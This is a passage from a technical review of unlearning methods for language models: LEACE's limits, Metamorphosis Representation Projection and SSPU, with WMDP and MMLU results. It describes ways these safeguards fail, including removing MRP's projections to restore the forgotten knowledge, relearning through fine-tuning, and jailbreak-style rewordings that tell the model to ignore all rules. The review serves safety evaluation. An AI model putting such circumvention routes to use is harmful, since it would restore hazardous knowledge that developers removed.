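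He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear erasure. Suppose a concept is linearly unreadable among examples with the same task label, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average activations for the two labels. The difference between the overall averages with and without the concept is then

$$\beta\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

where $\beta$ is how much more common label 1 is when the concept is present. Erasing the concept across the whole dataset requires this difference to be zero. If the concept and the label are associated, $\beta$ is not zero, so $m_1$ must equal $m_0$ and no linear predictor can read the task label. The only alternative is to leave the concept readable within the task groups. In a test on chest X-rays, LEACE erased whether a patient had a chest tube, but a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the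 same diagnosis.

By analogy, the concept could be "hazardous" and the task label "about viruses". If the two are correlated, erasing the concept from all texts must either remove some information about whether a text is about viruses or leave hazardous texts distinguishable from other texts about viruses.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, reduce the conflict with a projection that erases the concept but keeps the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label. This projection exists only if the concept and the label do not share a direction after whitening. They also prove that a linear classifier retrained without regularisation on the projected vectors makes the same predictions whichever projection is used, provided the projections delete the same directions. The choice of projection does matter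 for a language model whose later layers stay fixed, because those layers were trained on activations with useful information in its original place.

Erasing a concept from the activations, even perfectly, does not remove the model's knowledge. LEACE removes information about a label, such as a word's part of speech. A forget set also provides a label, which marks text as hazardous or harmless, but the hazardous knowledge consists of many separate facts, and erasing the label does not change the weights that store them.

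### Metamorphosis Representation Projection

Metamorphosis Representation Projection (MRP), from August 2025, applies activation projection to unlearning. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, insert a projection after a few of the model's MLP layers, two by default:

$$P = I - Q^\top Q$$

The rows of $Q$ are orthonormal directions to delete. Each unlearning request adds two of them per layer, out of the 4,096 in a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model. MRP chooses them in three steps:

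- It records the hidden states for 200 retain examples and computes an orthonormal basis for them.
- It projects that basis out of the hidden states for the forget examples and takes the leading principal components of what remains.
- It adds these components to the directions from earlier requests, then trains $Q$ to raise the loss on forget texts and keep it low on retain texts.

At the start of training, $P$ leaves the 200 sampled retain states unchanged. Training can then rotate $Q$ towards them, and only the retain loss discourages this. The starting point of $Q$ still matters a great deal. After four requests, MRP's combined score for forgetting and retention was 0.905, compared with 0.655 when $Q$ started from random directions. A score of 1 means chance accuracy on the forgotten subjects and no loss on the retained ones.

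The four requests covered physics, chemistry, biology and earth science in ScienceQA, a collection of school-level questions. The best earlier method, O³, scored 0.785. On the three WMDP subjects, MRP scored 0.891 and O³ scored 0.810. In both cases the retained subjects were language and social science, so the scores do not measure any damage to ordinary biology or computing knowledge.

For the relearning test, Wu and colleagues made the model forget questions on how genes produce traits, then trained it on two neighbouring biology topics, classification and heredity. After five passes, accuracy on the forgotten topic was 0.383 with MRP and 0.506 with the baselines. Guessing would score about 0.35, so the model recovered little usable knowledge with MRP. However, the topic was school genetics, and the researchers did not repeat the test on WMDP. Heredity questions also probably teach something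 about genes and traits, so the test doesn't separate recovered knowledge from new learning as cleanly as Deeb and Roger's test, which uses independent facts.

### Is the projection irreversible?

Wu and colleagues attribute this resistance to projections being irreversible. A single projection is indeed irreversible. One that sets the first entry to zero sends both $(3, 4)$ and $(7, 4)$ to $(0, 4)$, so the original vector cannot be determined from the result. But unlearning has to withstand changes to the model, and the model contains more than the projection's output.

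MRP trains only $Q$, about 100,000 parameters, and leaves the original weights unchanged. The layers before each projection still compute the information it deletes, and anyone with the weights can recover the original model by removing the projections. Under Deeb and Roger's definition, the unlearned weights reveal exactly as much about a forgotten fact as the original weights did, so MRP suppresses knowledge rather than removing it.

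A developer could make the deletion more permanent by multiplying a projection into a neighbouring weight matrix and releasing only the product, which no longer contains the deleted part of that matrix. Further training could still teach the model to carry the information in other directions, as it could if the projection were separate but impossible to remove. Suppose a layer writes a fact into the first of three entries, the projection deletes that entry, and the third is unused. If training changes the earlier weights so that they also write the fact into the third entry, the fact passes through the projection intact, and later layers can learn to read it there. A projection that deletes eight of 4,096 directions leaves 4,088 that could be used this way.

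A fixed projection can still slow relearning. The gradient that reaches the earlier layers also passes through $P$, so it carries no signal to restore the old route, and training has to build a new one. This plausibly explains the result of 0.383. A fixed projection would be most useful for a fine-tuning service whose provider keeps it in place and prevents customers from changing it. For published weights, the relevant tests would let the person retraining the model change or remove the projection. Wu and colleagues report no such tests.

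The claim also has a technical gap, because the published algorithm updates $Q$ by gradient steps and restores orthonormal rows only when another request arrives. If a row's squared length ends at 1.02 instead of 1, $I - Q^\top Q$ reverses the component along that row and shrinks it to 2% of its size instead of deleting it. Unless the code includes a correction that the algorithm omits, the final map may not be a projection and may even be invertible.

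### SAE-Guided Subspace Projection Unlearning

SAE-Guided Subspace Projection Unlearning (SSPU) uses activations to choose its subspaces but changes the model's weights. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) presented it at the language-processing conference EMNLP in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers call these directions features, and many respond to a recognisable topic.

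SSPU measures how strongly each feature responds to cybersecurity texts from WMDP and to Wikipedia text. Among the features with a high ratio of the first to the second, it takes the $K$ that respond most strongly to the cybersecurity texts. It also takes the $K$ features that respond to them least. Orthonormal bases for the two groups, $U_{\text{rel}}$ and $U_{\text{irr}}$, define a relevant and an irrelevant subspace. Training then minimises

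$$\lVert h_f - c \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h_r - h_r^{0} \rVert^2 + \lambda \left\lVert (I - U_{\text{rel}}U_{\text{rel}}^\top)(\theta - \theta_0) \right\rVert^2$$

The first term pushes the hidden states $h_f$ for forget texts towards $c$, a random vector projected into the irrelevant subspace. The second keeps the hidden states for retain texts near their original values. These two terms are the same as RMU's except for the choice of $c$. The third term penalises weight changes that lie outside the relevant subspace, so it is a soft version of projecting the update onto that subspace.

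The table gives percent accuracy for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. GSM8K is a set of school math problems. Clamping edits activations directly by setting a cybersecurity feature to a large negative value whenever it becomes active.

| Method | Gemma: WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | GSM8K | Llama: WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.6 | 56.8 | 43.8 | 46.0 | 68.0 | 77.3 |
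| Clamping | 29.9 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 34.6 | 31.2 | 0.0 |
| RMU | 27.1 | 56.0 | 39.8 | 26.2 | 26.7 | 1.2 |
| SSPU | 23.9 | 55.6 | 42.1 | 26.1 | 62.4 | 23.4 |

SSPU's main reported advantage over RMU is that it lowered Gemma's cybersecurity score by 3.22 points more. Random guessing scores 25%, so only about two of those points can reflect additional forgetting. On Llama, the two methods removed hazardous knowledge equally well, but RMU severely damaged the model. In Li and colleagues' earlier work on larger models, RMU lowered MMLU scores by only one or two points, so the settings used here were probably a poor fit for RMU. After SSPU, Llama kept most of its general knowledge but lost more than two-thirds of its accuracy on mathematics.

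Wang and colleagues tested robustness by rewording the cybersecurity questions, for example as part of a story or with an instruction to ignore all rules. SSPU stayed at or below 25%, while clamping ranged from 33% to 42%. The paper does not test relearning. There is some reason to doubt that SSPU would resist it, because SSPU concentrates weight changes in features that are prominent across the forget set. CIR and MCU avoid the directions that forget texts share because retraining tends to restore them.

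### Features shared between tasks

SSPU may remove more than cybersecurity knowledge because a feature can belong to several topics. Wang and colleagues suggest that clamping causes damage for this reason, since different tasks may be coupled in the features. Their list of the twenty features most relevant to cybersecurity supports this explanation. It includes software vulnerabilities and cyber threats, but also data centres, information technology in general, and the packet headers that route ordinary network traffic. Wikipedia text contains relatively little about such subjects, so the comparison with it cannot separate attack techniques from everyday computing. Using ordinary technical text as the retain set might exclude the general features, but it could also exclude features for knowledge that attackers and defenders both use.

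The relevant and irrelevant subspaces can also overlap. Wang and colleagues describe the irrelevant subspace as orthogonal to every relevant direction, but they build the two bases separately, with no step that makes them orthogonal to each other. Gemma's hidden states have 2,304 entries, and one of the sizes tested was 1,000 features in each group. At that size, if the two groups' directions were unrelated, a target vector from the irrelevant subspace would have about 43% of its squared length in the relevant subspace.

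Varying the penalty on Llama, with $K = 100$, exposed the same trade-off as in retain-orthogonal methods:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.2% | 24.2% |
| 0.0001 | 23.9% | 47.2% |
| 0.001 | 29.3% | 63.6% |
| 0.01 | 41.4% | 65.4% |

With no penalty, the model lost its general knowledge along with the hazardous knowledge. The strongest penalty protected most of its general knowledge but left the cybersecurity score within five points of the original 46.0%. Raising the number of features, $K$, from 50 to 1,000 at a penalty of 0.001 improved forgetting, lowering the cybersecurity score from 32.0% to 26.0%, but it also lowered MMLU from 65.7% to 56.6%.
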